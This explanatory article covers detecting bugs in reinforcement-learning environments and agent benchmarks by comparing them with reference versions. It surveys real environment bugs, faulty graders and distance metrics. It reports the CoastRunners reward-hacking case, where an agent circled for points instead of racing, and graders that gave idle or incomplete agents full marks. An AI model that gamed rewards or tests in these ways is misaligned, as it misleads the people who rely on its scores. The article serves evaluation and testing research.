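# Detecting bugs in reinforcement-learning environments by comparing learned transition and reward models against a reference

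## Environments, references and what counts as a bug

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts inside an environment, a second program that is often a game or a physics simulation. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. Researchers use environments both to train agents and to score them, so if an environment contains a programming error, they train or score the agent on a task they didn't intend.

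One way to look for such errors is to compare the suspect program, called the test environment, with a trusted version, called the reference environment. A tester trains a model to predict how the reference behaves, lets an agent act in the test environment, and flags that environment if its behaviour differs too much from the predictions. *Play to Grade* (Nie, Brunskill and Piech, 2021) describes this method. It was designed to grade games that students had written for a programming course, not to check research benchmarks, and several of its assumptions come from the classroom.

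### An environment as a Markov decision process

An environment is usually described formally as a Markov decision process (MDP). Nie and colleagues use a deterministic MDP, M = ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T maps a state and an action to the next state, T(s, a), and the reward function R maps them to a number, R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

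Taxi, a small game in Gymnasium, illustrates all four. Gymnasium is a standard library of environments that the Farama Foundation maintains. In the game, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to fetch a passenger from one of four marked squares and take them to another. According to the Farama Foundation's *Taxi* page, a state consists of the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's location (four squares, or inside the taxi) and the destination (four squares), so S has 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 members. A has six actions: four moves, pick up and drop off. R gives −1 for an ordinary step, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and +20 for a delivery. T moves the taxi one square in the chosen direction unless a wall blocks it. The episode starts in a random state and ends with the delivery or, under a time limit, after 200 steps.

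Taxi also has an optional rain setting, in which the taxi moves in the direction the agent chooses 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. T then has to give a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state.

### Where bugs enter

The rain setting did not behave as its documentation described, and the maintainers corrected this bug in a new version of the game in April 2026, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026). Here, an environment bug means an unintended difference between an environment's behavior and the behavior its specification or a reference defines. The rain bug was in the transition function. Bugs can also occur in the rewards, the observations (the part of the state that the agent sees) and the way episodes start and end. Widely used environments have had bugs of all these kinds.

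Transition bugs in physics simulations are often wrong constants. In three successive versions of Walker2D, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, so the right foot slid more than it should have. In Pusher, where a robot arm pushes a block to a goal, the block was lighter than air. This error began to cause trouble when users moved to version 3 of MuJoCo, the underlying physics engine.

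Walker2D also had a reward bug. The robot is supposed to get a fixed bonus for every step on which it is "healthy", roughly meaning upright, but the code gave the bonus on every step. Under the default settings an episode ends when the robot falls, so the extra reward should come to about one step's bonus per episode. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announced the corrected versions, also lists a contact-force penalty that was always 0. It estimates that "hundreds if not thousands" of academic papers used this family of environments. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot runs to a goal. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics library explain that in one mode the code moved the goal before computing the reward, so the reward was zero even when the robot arrived.

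With an observation bug, the underlying simulation may still be correct. *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reports such a bug in another robot environment. The agent should have received 84 numbers describing contact forces, but all of them stayed at zero throughout 10 million random steps.

Bugs at episode boundaries are less visible. Lunar Lander did not fully clear the old world on a reset, so runs that should have been identical sometimes differed. It also failed to draw new random wind for each episode. CarRacing reported a completed track as a "truncation" instead of a "termination". A termination is a real end of the task, whereas a truncation is an outside cut-off such as a time limit. The distinction matters to learning algorithms because a truncated episode could have continued to earn reward, but a terminated one could not. Older environments used a single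 "done" flag for both. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes how the library split this flag in two.

Some faults occur just outside the environment, in the code that passes its outputs to the training program. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists several from real libraries, including one that turned continuous actions into whole numbers.

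### Two fault taxonomies

Release notes record the bugs that maintainers fixed. For a wider view, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, examined 2,787 developer posts, 1,120 from GitHub and 1,667 from Stack Exchange, and sorted the faults they found into 48 types under eight headings. Most headings concern the agent and its training, such as the exploration rate or the updates of its neural network. The headings that concern the environment cover reward functions (for example, one that ignores some possible actions), wrongly set termination and timeout flags, states that omit information the agent needs, badly chosen action spaces, and forgotten resets. The taxonomy extends the one in Nikanjam and colleagues' *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), which already included programs that fail to advance the environment or that reset it at the wrong point.

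Not all of these are environment bugs. A forgotten reset is a mistake in the code that calls the environment. A sparse reward, one that arrives only at the end of an episode, makes learning hard but may be what the designer specified, and a comparison with a reference that gives the same sparse reward would show no difference. Thomas and colleagues also built a tool that injects faults of these kinds into working programs. The eight faults they implemented all change settings of the learning algorithm. They left out making the reward sparse because that requires knowing how each environment computes its reward.

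Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, did inject faults at the environment's side. Mutation testing means planting faults on purpose to see whether a test notices them. Their tool, RLMutation, has four environment-level faults, each of which corrupts what the agent receives after an action:

- Reward Noise adds random noise to the true reward.
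- Repeat returns the previous observation and reward again.
- Random returns a next state and reward that belong to each other but come from some unrelated moment.
- Mangled returns a next state and a reward that belong neither to the action nor to each other.

Tambon and colleagues list faulty sensors, mistakes in environment design and deliberate attacks as possible causes. They count a missing terminal state as a fault in the agent's code, while Thomas and colleagues attribute wrong termination flags to the environment. Both classifications are defensible because both programs must handle the end of an episode, and either can get it wrong.

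### The oracle problem

When an agent reaches a faulty state in a game, a crash makes the fault obvious. But if a ball passes through a paddle, the game continues, and nothing in the recorded trajectory marks the fault. Detecting it requires what software testers call an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an observed output is correct. The difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem.

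Much of the earlier work on finding game bugs with reinforcement learning concentrated on exploration, rewarding agents for reaching as many different states as possible or for reaching unfamiliar ones. Nie and colleagues call exploration "only half of the challenge" and object that this approach relies on the strong assumption that someone will recognise a bug once the agent has reached it.

HighwayEnv, a collection of driving environments, shows how long it can take to recognise faulty behaviour as a bug. Each simulated car looks for the nearest vehicles ahead and behind before deciding what to do. Until version 1.12, that search covered only the current segment of the lane, so it missed cars just past the segment's end (Farama Foundation, *Neighbour vehicles*). At intersections, cars ran into each other and blocked the road. HighwayEnv's developer had seen the collisions and attributed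 them to the simplicity of the driving rules: "I figured it was fine for my own purpose" (Farama Foundation, intersection environment page). The fix came in July 2026 and led to new versions of ten environments, which are listed in HighwayEnv's *Release Notes* (Farama Foundation, 2026). Anyone who ran the old program could reach the faulty states, but they had no correct intersection to compare them with.

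The agent's score is a weak oracle for bugs. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 agents with each fault and 20 without, for three learning algorithms on two games. They counted a fault as found if, in at least 80% of pairs, the agent trained with the fault earned less than 90% of its healthy partner's average reward. By this criterion, they found Mangled and Random in all six combinations of algorithm and game. They found Repeat in only two, even though it was applied at every step, and Reward Noise in none.

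Deciding whether a transition is right requires knowledge of the game and of what its designer wanted. With a reference environment, a tester can instead check whether the reference would have produced the same transition, which requires only the reference.

### Different from the reference, or wrong?

An environment can match its reference and still be wrong, because the reference itself may contain bugs. The Farama Foundation still distributes the original intersection environment, with its colliding cars, as "preserved for reproducibility", but recommends the corrected version for new experiments. A tester who used the original as the reference would flag the corrected version as buggy and pass any copy that reproduced the collisions. That might be the right verdict for a researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment. Similarly, the uneven feet of Walker2D are a bug in a robot simulation,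 but a researcher would need to keep them to reproduce earlier results.

Harmless variation causes the opposite problem. Nie and colleagues study student programs for Bounce, a one-player version of Pong in which the player bounces a ball into a goal with a paddle. Of the three unusual programs they show, only the one that switches to a random visual theme whenever the ball hits a wall counts as correct. One of the others launches several balls at the start, and the other awards two points when the ball hits the paddle.

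A program that changes its colour theme when the ball touches a wall passes because Nie and colleagues describe each state by the positions and velocities of the objects, which leaves out colour. They also allow states made of screenshots, and with those the same program would differ from a reference with a fixed theme as soon as the ball touched a wall. The choice of state space therefore partly determines what can count as a bug before anyone trains a model.

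The program with several balls is harder to classify, because a student may have added them for fun. Nie and colleagues label programs using a list of which commands are legal and illegal under each condition. The list makes more than one "launch new ball" under "when run" illegal, so they call this program broken. "Bug" here means a departure from the assignment. They suggest that future work might separate truly broken programs from those that are playable but different.

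### The task in Play to Grade

Nie and colleagues treat grading as a classification problem. Each student program is an MDP, Mₙ = ⟨S, A, Tₙ, Rₙ⟩, with a label yₙ that is 0 if the program has no bug and 1 if it has at least one. All programs share the same states and actions, and only the transition and reward functions vary. The actions are easy to share because the assignment tells students how the player controls the game. The states can be shared if the state description includes every object on the canvas or consists of screenshots. The system gets a small set of labelled programs from the teacher, usually fewer than 20, and has to label the rest, but it does not have to identify the bugs.

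This is useful because there are too many programs to grade by hand. Nie and colleagues estimate that a teacher needs between 20 seconds and 10 minutes to play and grade one program, which adds up to about 9.5 years of work for a single assignment on Code.org, the platform that Bounce comes from. Their dataset alone contains 711,274 submissions. Ordinary unit tests are unsuitable because a game needs a player who reacts to it, and grading from the code alone is unreliable because two nearly identical programs can behave very differently.

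If the tester had full access to the reference environment M, the comparison would need no machine learning. Whenever the agent took an action a in a state s of the test environment M′, the tester would compare what M′ returned with the transition T(s, a) and reward R(s, a) from M. Adding up the differences would give a distance between the two environments, and a large enough distance would mean a bug.

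Nie and colleagues assume that the tester can run the reference only in whole episodes, and cannot put the ball at a chosen spot with a chosen velocity to see what happens next. Playing the same actions in both programs does not help either, because each episode begins in a random state, with the ball leaving in a different direction, and the tester cannot set a seed to make two runs start alike. The two balls would be in different places from the start, and the mismatch would not be evidence of a bug.

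The tester can play the reference many times, record the trajectories, and train a model on them to predict the next state and reward. The model accepts any state of the test environment, including states that the reference never passed through exactly, and its predictions are used in place of T(s, a) and R(s, a), which the tester can't look up. However, a mismatch may now come from the model's own error. Randomness can also cause mismatches. The formal definition is deterministic apart from the starting state, but a Bounce program can launch a new ball mid-game, and no model can predict which way that ball will go.

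Nie and colleagues chose a setting with these limits on access, but many research environments are more open. Gymnasium lets users fix the seed when they reset an environment. The Farama Foundation has also proposed an interface, FuncEnv, that exposes the transition function, so users can pass in any state and action and get the next state. A tester with a reference of that kind can run the two environments side by side from matched starts and needs a learned model much less.

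## How environment bugs distort the evaluation of agents

Testers need a reference environment because bugs often don't show up in agents' scores. Tambon and colleagues found that comparing average rewards never exposed the noise they added to rewards. Gou and Lu later tested whether scores reveal bugs, using faults as small as one wrong value in a whole training run.

### Faults that leave the learning curve intact

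Gou and Lu studied how an environment communicates with the trainer, the program that collects the agent's experience and updates its policy (its rule for picking actions). The two often run in separate processes or on separate machines, and they exchange every observation, action and reward as messages. Gou and Lu built a connection that makes training exactly repeatable on one machine, so they could train an agent twice from the same random seed, once with a fault in the messages and once without.

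The agents learned four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), running on two legs (HalfCheetah), hopping on one (Hopper) and pushing an object with a robot arm (Pusher). Most faults altered an observation, an action, a reward or the last observation of an episode, either by replacing it with zeros, a stale value from the previous step or the value from another copy of the environment, or by rounding it to lower precision. The remaining faults halved the range of actions, skipped steps, added false episode endings, or dropped or mislabelled real ones. Each fault affected a single value, 1% of the values it could reach, or all of them. Pendulum also had runs at 0.1% and 10%.

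Until then, Gou and Lu had trusted their connection because agents still learned through it. They turned this into a check that flagged a run if its average return (the total reward of an episode) did not rise by a set amount during training, such as 500 on Pendulum. The check flagged at most 10% of faulty runs on any task when the fault affected at most 10% of values, and fewer than half when every value was wrong. A second check flagged a run if its final return differed from the average of ten fault-free runs by more than three standard deviations. It flagged at most 21% of faulty runs, except when every value was wrong.

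| Task | Faulty runs flagged by the gain threshold, every value wrong | Median change in final return from one wrong value | Standard deviation of final return between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 43% | 15 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 35% | 85 | 146 |
| Hopper | 48% | 197 | 259 |
| Pusher | 33% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The last two columns show why the misses occur. A single wrong value changes the outcome of training about as much as a new random seed does, so nobody can tell from the final return which of them caused a change.

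Gou and Lu then ran all 1,060 final policies for 50 episodes each in a clean environment. Of the 728 runs that had a boundary fault and passed both checks, 723 produced a policy that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones. Most faults that the checks missed therefore did little damage to what the agent learned. The four tasks tested give rewards at every step, and Gou and Lu warn that the result may not hold where rewards are rare, or for agents that learn from images or on real robots.

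The reported numbers can be wrong even when the policy is fine, and sometimes the policy is bad too. When the trainer received zero for every reward, the logged return was 0, which is the best possible result on Pendulum and Pusher. The Pendulum policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. The gain threshold flagged these runs because a return that stays at zero never rises, but a reader who saw only the final return would have thought the failed agents had performed perfectly.

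Two records kept at the environment did much better. Gou and Lu built the more detailed one, the step ledger, by putting one recorder around the environment and another on the trainer's side, then comparing the two step by step. This exposed the fault in all 585 faulty runs on the three tasks where they tried it, and located the first wrong value each time. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without a boundary fault. On Pendulum, it added a median of 3% to training time. The simpler record held only the number, length and return of episodes. Comparing it with the trainer's log exposed faults in the log and most faults that changed rewards or episode ends. This comparison missed corrupted observations and actions because they leave those totals the same on both sides.

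The ledger finds boundary faults by construction because they are differences between the two sides, but it can't find a bug inside the environment. For example, if a robot's foot has the wrong friction, both recorders will store the same wrong movement.

### Agent error or environment error

A low score can also be ambiguous. When a warehouse robot fails to deliver a package, its policy may be bad, or a pallet may be blocking every route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIProbe, a tool for distinguishing these cases. Differential testing means giving the same input to two independent programs and comparing what they do. Here the two programs are the agent and a planner that searches for a solution.

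AIProbe starts from a file that lists the adjustable features of an environment, such as grid size and the number of lava tiles. It generates varied layouts by dividing the range of each feature into equal intervals and sampling from every interval. For each layout, it then samples tasks, each consisting of a start state and a goal state. A planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator until one reaches the goal safely. It has the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's policy or world model. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If there is no safe plan, it records an environment error.

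In the lava game, on average 6,815 of 10,000 generated tasks were impossible, and the unmodified agent solved all the others. Its raw success rate would have been about 32%, although it made no mistakes. Mehta and colleagues also tested an agent whose description of the world left out the lava. It failed on about 2,138 of the feasible tasks, which would put its raw success rate near 10%. In an aircraft-avoidance simulation, by contrast, only about 25 of 10,000 tasks were impossible, and the agent made about 263 errors.

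The method depends on how far the planner can search. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, which left most of them unclassified. In a walking task, the agent failed about 7,880 times, but Mehta and colleagues could not determine the cause of any of these failures because the planner requires a deterministic simulator and the physics engine was not fully deterministic.

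An "environment error" in this sense is also narrower than an environment bug. The planner tries its actions in the same simulator as the agent, so AIProbe can detect a bug that makes the goal unreachable. If a bug only makes the task harder, the planner can still reach the goal, and AIProbe classifies the agent's failure as an agent error. Mehta and colleagues also class a wrong reward function as an agent error, even though the agent may have learned from faulty rewards from its environment.

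Practitioners who train language-model agents face the same question, usually without a planner. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning at Gemini, describes a simulated customer database that returns out-of-date records under heavy load. A sales agent acts sensibly on those records, is penalized and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W recommends reading trajectories and sorting the failures by cause. If the environment fails in more than 5% of episodes, Auriel W advises repairing it before blaming the model, though the 5% figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measured threshold.

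### Capable agents scored too low

A language-model agent typically acts in a container with files and programs, or in a simulated company database. Its reward comes from a grader, which is a program or another model that checks the result, so a faulty grader is a bug in the reward function. Recent audits have found many such bugs.

In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark in which agents collect data from several sources and turn it into specified tables. Their agent had produced 22.66% of the tables correctly. Among 81 tasks that it failed despite producing output, 82.7% had at least one error caused by the benchmark. Some graders rejected correct answers because of formatting, such as how percentages were written. For 30 columns, no reasonable reading of the instructions led to the expected values.

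The 82.7% figure is easy to overinterpret, because a single bad column is enough for a task to be counted. Of the columns the grader marked wrong, 33.0% were due to errors in the benchmark and the rest to errors by the agent. After Zanoli and colleagues relaxed the grader and removed the 30 columns, the same agent and model scored 32.51%, so the agent was better than its original score suggested but still failed on about two thirds of the tables.

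Coding benchmarks have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and its graders run tests on the agent's fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

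OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of these faults can raise scores, because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks.

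### Incapable agents scored too high

Audits that start from failed attempts will mostly find graders that are too strict. To find lenient ones, an auditor has to submit work that ought to fail. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for six benchmarks. One of them, τ²-bench, has an agent serve simulated customers. Its grader's main check compares the final state of a database with the state a correct solution would leave.

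On 24 airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, usually because the agent should not carry out a request. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it received full marks on the 23 of these tasks that had no other check. On 33 further tasks, out of 146 that Zhang and colleagues examined, the grader rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near miss, such as a solution missing a required step.

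Zhang and colleagues also found lenient graders in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, where the reference patch still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks after they removed one block of its changes. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 graders accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. One of them passed a medical-style survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times. Zhang and colleagues confirmed each of these cases by running the submission through the real grader, which is firmer evidence than a reviewer's opinion that a test looks weak.

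### Changed rankings

A bug distorts comparisons between agents when it changes their scores by different amounts. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) documents such a bug in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The reward function resets the customer database and replays the correct solution to work out what the final state should be, but it never restores the agent's version of the database. The benchmark's own program is unaffected because it takes its score before the reset. Chen's evaluation program scored each episode again afterwards, so it compared the correct solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

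Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 episodes on a clean database. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the agents did not all lose the same amount:

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 → 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 → 4 |

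The bug hid a gap of almost nine points between Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The original lead of 0.3 percentage points was too small to be meaningful.

Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had a milder effect. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks and re-tested 19 agents on the repaired version. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and rankings by up to three places, but the overall order stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.958). The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little to help agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

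Resource limits can also distort comparisons. Using the same model, GPT-5.4, the agent program Codex scored about 20 points higher than another, Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit, so Codex had scored higher mainly because it was faster.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey so far. It used an AI auditor to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. Dropping the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%. These figures need some caution. When the paper compared the auditor's findings with lists of known defects, 41% to 58% matched strictly, though the lists were not always complete. Dropping difficult tasks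 also raises an average whether or not the tasks are broken, so re-running agents on repaired tasks, as Buchanan and colleagues did, gives better evidence of how defects affect scores.

In conventional reinforcement learning, inconsistent reward functions across versions of the Meta-World benchmark led researchers to draw incorrect conclusions about which algorithms performed better, according to *Meta-World+* (2025). *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes five recurring defects that can bias such comparisons without raising an error, and gives a measured case of each from one benchmark.

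### A badly chosen reward

In all these cases, someone could in principle identify a mistake in a program or task. An agent can also earn a misleading score in an environment that works exactly as written. The classic example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the course, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

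The mistake in CoastRunners was to use the game's points, which it awarded correctly, as a measure of racing. In Walker2D, the rule for the health bonus was sensible, but the code applied it wrongly. Both kinds of mistake can give a poor agent a good score. However, comparing CoastRunners with a reference copy would reveal no difference, because the copy would award the same points for circling in the lagoon.

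### What a reference could have exposed

Comparison with a reference works when a correct version of the same program exists. In Chen's case, the clean database was the reference, and replaying the agent's actions there exposed the false passes. Meta-World is an even simpler case. Passing the same states and actions to both reward functions would have shown that they disagree, although the disagreement alone would not show which version to prefer.

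Comparison against a reference would also have helped with some of the 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench. In 12 of them, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed after the benchmark's release. The environment at release is a natural reference for these tasks. Buchanan and colleagues use a test that takes less work, in which they re-run a known correct solution and check whether it still passes. That test covers a single trajectory, so it could miss a change that breaks only some other valid solution.

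A reference would not have exposed most of the grader defects. The idle agent passes in the official version of τ²-bench, so a faithful copy would pass it too. Auditors found these defects by using solutions they already knew to be right or wrong, which requires knowledge of the task. A reference would also miss the impossible layouts in AIProbe's lava game, because a correct copy of the game would be just as impossible to solve.

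The boundary faults of Gou and Lu differ in how easily they can be detected. If every reward arrives as zero, the tester will find the fault at the first comparison where the reference gives a nonzero reward. A single wrong value in a Pendulum run of 102,400 steps is harder to find, because the tester would have to check that exact step. Rounding errors could easily be smaller than the error of a learned model and so be missed.

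A comparison can also show a large difference where there is no bug. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compared 350 pairs of released simulator versions across eleven environments. In one environment, a cart balancing a double pendulum, the two versions in thirteen pairs drifted so far apart that the physics seemed to have changed. The cause was a rounding difference in the last digit, which was negligible at the first step but grew as the pendulum's chaotic motion magnified it. Over a whole episode, it looked like the largest change in the audit.

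## Measuring how far apart two environments are

In the double-pendulum audit, two versions of a simulator agreed almost perfectly over one step and drifted far apart over an episode. A tester therefore has to decide what to measure before calling a difference large. Nie and colleagues compare single steps. For each state, they take the action on which the test environment M′ departs furthest from the reference M, and they add up these departures over all states:

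D(M, M′) = Σₛ maxₐ [ α |R(s, a) − R′(s, a)| + β ‖T(s, a) − T′(s, a)‖ ]

The first term is the difference between the two rewards, and the second is the distance between the two next states. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. Both environments start every comparison from the same state, so a rounding difference can't build up from step to step as it did with the pendulum.

### A corridor with two bugs

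Take a corridor of five cells, 1 to 5, in which an agent moves left or right. Moving right from cell 4 into cell 5 pays 1 and ends the episode. All other moves pay nothing. The test environment has two bugs:

- Bug A leaves the agent in cell 3 when it moves right from cell 3.
- Bug B pays 0.5 instead of 1 for the move into cell 5.

Let α = β = 1, and let the distance between two cells be the difference between their numbers. The environments agree in cells 1 and 2. In cell 3, the reference moves the agent to cell 4 but the test environment keeps it in cell 3, which contributes 1. In cell 4, the test environment gives the right next state but a reward that is 0.5 too low, which contributes 0.5, so D = 1.5. Cells 3 and 4 are differential states, in which the two environments respond differently to some action. Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, a second bug in cell 3 that also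 blocked the move to the left would not change D.

Computing D this way requires visiting every state, which is impossible in a game like Bounce, where positions and velocities vary continuously. Nie and colleagues therefore estimate the distance by averaging over the steps an agent takes, using a learned model as the reference. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 1 and always moves right takes two correct steps and then gets stuck in cell 3. Eight of its first ten steps differ from the reference by 1, so the average is 0.8. The agent never reaches cell 4, so it never encounters bug B. With bug A fixed, the agent finishes in four steps, and the average is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125.

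### Sums, averages, maxima and counts

The table compares several ways of combining the differences. All rows except the first use the steps of the always-right agent.

| Measure | Both bugs | Bug B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all states (D) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over visited steps | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Largest difference on a visited step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steps with a difference above 0.25 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
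| Steps with a difference above 0.6 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 4 |

The sum includes bug B even while bug A blocks the way to it, which helps a developer who wants to fix every bug. But the sum also includes the learned model's small errors. If the model were off by 0.01 in each of 1,000 cells, those errors alone would add up to 10, far more than the two real bugs contribute.

Averaging removes the dependence on the number of states, but the result depends on the agent and on how long it runs. If the agent that always moves right continued for 100 steps, its average would rise from 0.8 to 0.98. An agent that always moved left would average 0. A rare bug also has little effect on the average over a long episode. In a corridor of 1,000 cells with bug B at the end, the agent would meet one difference of 0.5 in 999 steps, for an average of about 0.0005. Nie and colleagues argue that one differential state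 is enough to tell two environments apart because D is a sum, but that argument doesn't apply to the average that their detector computes.

The maximum keeps a rare bug visible, but a single bad prediction by the learned model can cause a false alarm. Counting the steps above a step threshold δ is a compromise. The count ignores model errors smaller than δ, however many there are, but it also misses bugs smaller than δ. Nie and colleagues use such a count as the goal of the test agent, the policy that acts in the test environment to expose bugs, and use the average for the final verdict.

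### The origin of the distance

Nie and colleagues adapted their formula from Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, who had a different purpose. They wanted to shrink large MDPs by merging states that behave alike. An exact test for this already existed, called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. The test is brittle, since a reward of 0.001 instead of 0 is enough to make two states count as different. Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a distance between two states s and u:

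d(s, u) = maxₐ [ c_R · (difference in reward) + c_T · (distance between the probabilities of next states) ]

The older metric compares two states of one MDP, whereas Nie and colleagues compare the same state in two MDPs and then sum over states. They also changed the meaning of the second term. In the main version of the older metric, the distance between next states is d itself, so two next states are close if the agent faces similar rewards and choices from there on. Nie and colleagues instead use a norm on the states' coordinates. If a bug sent the agent to the wrong side of a symmetrical room, the older metric would give a distance of 0, and the norm would give the width of the room. A teacher would probably want to know about that bug, even though it wouldn't change any agent's score.

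In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) extended the older metric to pairs of MDPs and kept its recursive form. They proved that the distance between a state in one MDP and a state in the other is at least the difference between the best scores an agent could achieve from them. Their longer version, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), also covers pairs of MDPs with different action sets, to which the formula for D doesn't apply.

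### Weights, norms and units

Rewards and positions have different units, so α and β set how much an error in one counts relative to an error in the other. Nie and colleagues leave the choice of weights open. Ferns and colleagues suggest the weights c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, these weights make a completely wrong transition count 99 times as much as a reward error of 1. The same ratio appears in a bound that Tao and colleagues derive for two environments that share their states, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Transition errors get more weight because a wrong next state can lose the agent all the reward it would have earned afterwards, whereas a wrong reward affects only one step.

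These weights are too conservative for the corridor. If any wrong next cell counts as 1, bug A contributes 0.99 and bug B contributes 0.005, a ratio of 198 to 1. But an agent that starts in cell 1 loses a reward of 1 to bug A and 0.5 to bug B, a ratio of only 2 to 1. The ratios differ because the weights allow for environments that give a reward at every step, while the corridor gives a reward only once.

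The norm ‖·‖ turns the difference between two states into one number. Nie and colleagues allow any norm for continuous states. For discrete states they use an indicator, which is 0 if the next states match and 1 if they don't. An indicator makes sense for Taxi, whose 500 states have no natural distance between them. In the corridor it would ignore how far apart the states are, so a bug that moved the agent from cell 3 back to cell 1 would count the same as one that left it in cell 3.

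With many state variables, the choice of norm can decide what the detector notices. For the Ant robot's 84 contact-force readings, compare an error of 0.1 in all of them with an error of 1 in just one:

| Norm | 0.1 in all 84 readings | 1 in one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 8.4 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.92 | 1 |
| Largest error | 0.1 | 1 |

If the learned model is slightly wrong everywhere and the bug affects one reading, the model's small errors add up and hide the bug in the sum of absolute errors, so the largest error is a better measure. The sum is better for a bug that shifts every reading a little.

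Units matter for the same reason. If a wall in Bounce fails to reverse a ball moving at 2 pixels per step, the velocity is wrong by 4, which counts for less than a 5-pixel error in the predicted position. A common remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation in the reference trajectories. This fails for a variable that never changes in the reference, because its standard deviation is zero, yet a change in such a variable would be especially good evidence of a bug. The tester can avoid dividing by zero by setting a small minimum for the divisor.

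### Random transitions

The formula for D doesn't cover random transitions such as Taxi's rain or Bounce's ball launches. A model that predicts a single next state can fail completely on them.

If the reference environment moves a piece by +1 or −1 with equal chance, a model trained on it to minimise squared error predicts the mean, which is no movement. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) notes that deterministic predictors learn the mean of the possible futures. Since the piece always moves, the prediction is wrong by 1 at every step. If a bug makes the piece always move by +1, the prediction is still wrong by 1 at every step, so the detector can't tell the two environments apart.

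Training on absolute error, as Nie and colleagues do, may even reverse the result. Any prediction between −1 and +1 has the same expected error on the reference, so the model might learn to predict +1. Its error would then be 2 on half of the reference's steps and 0 on every step of the bugged version. The detector would therefore score the bugged environment as closer to the reference than the reference itself.

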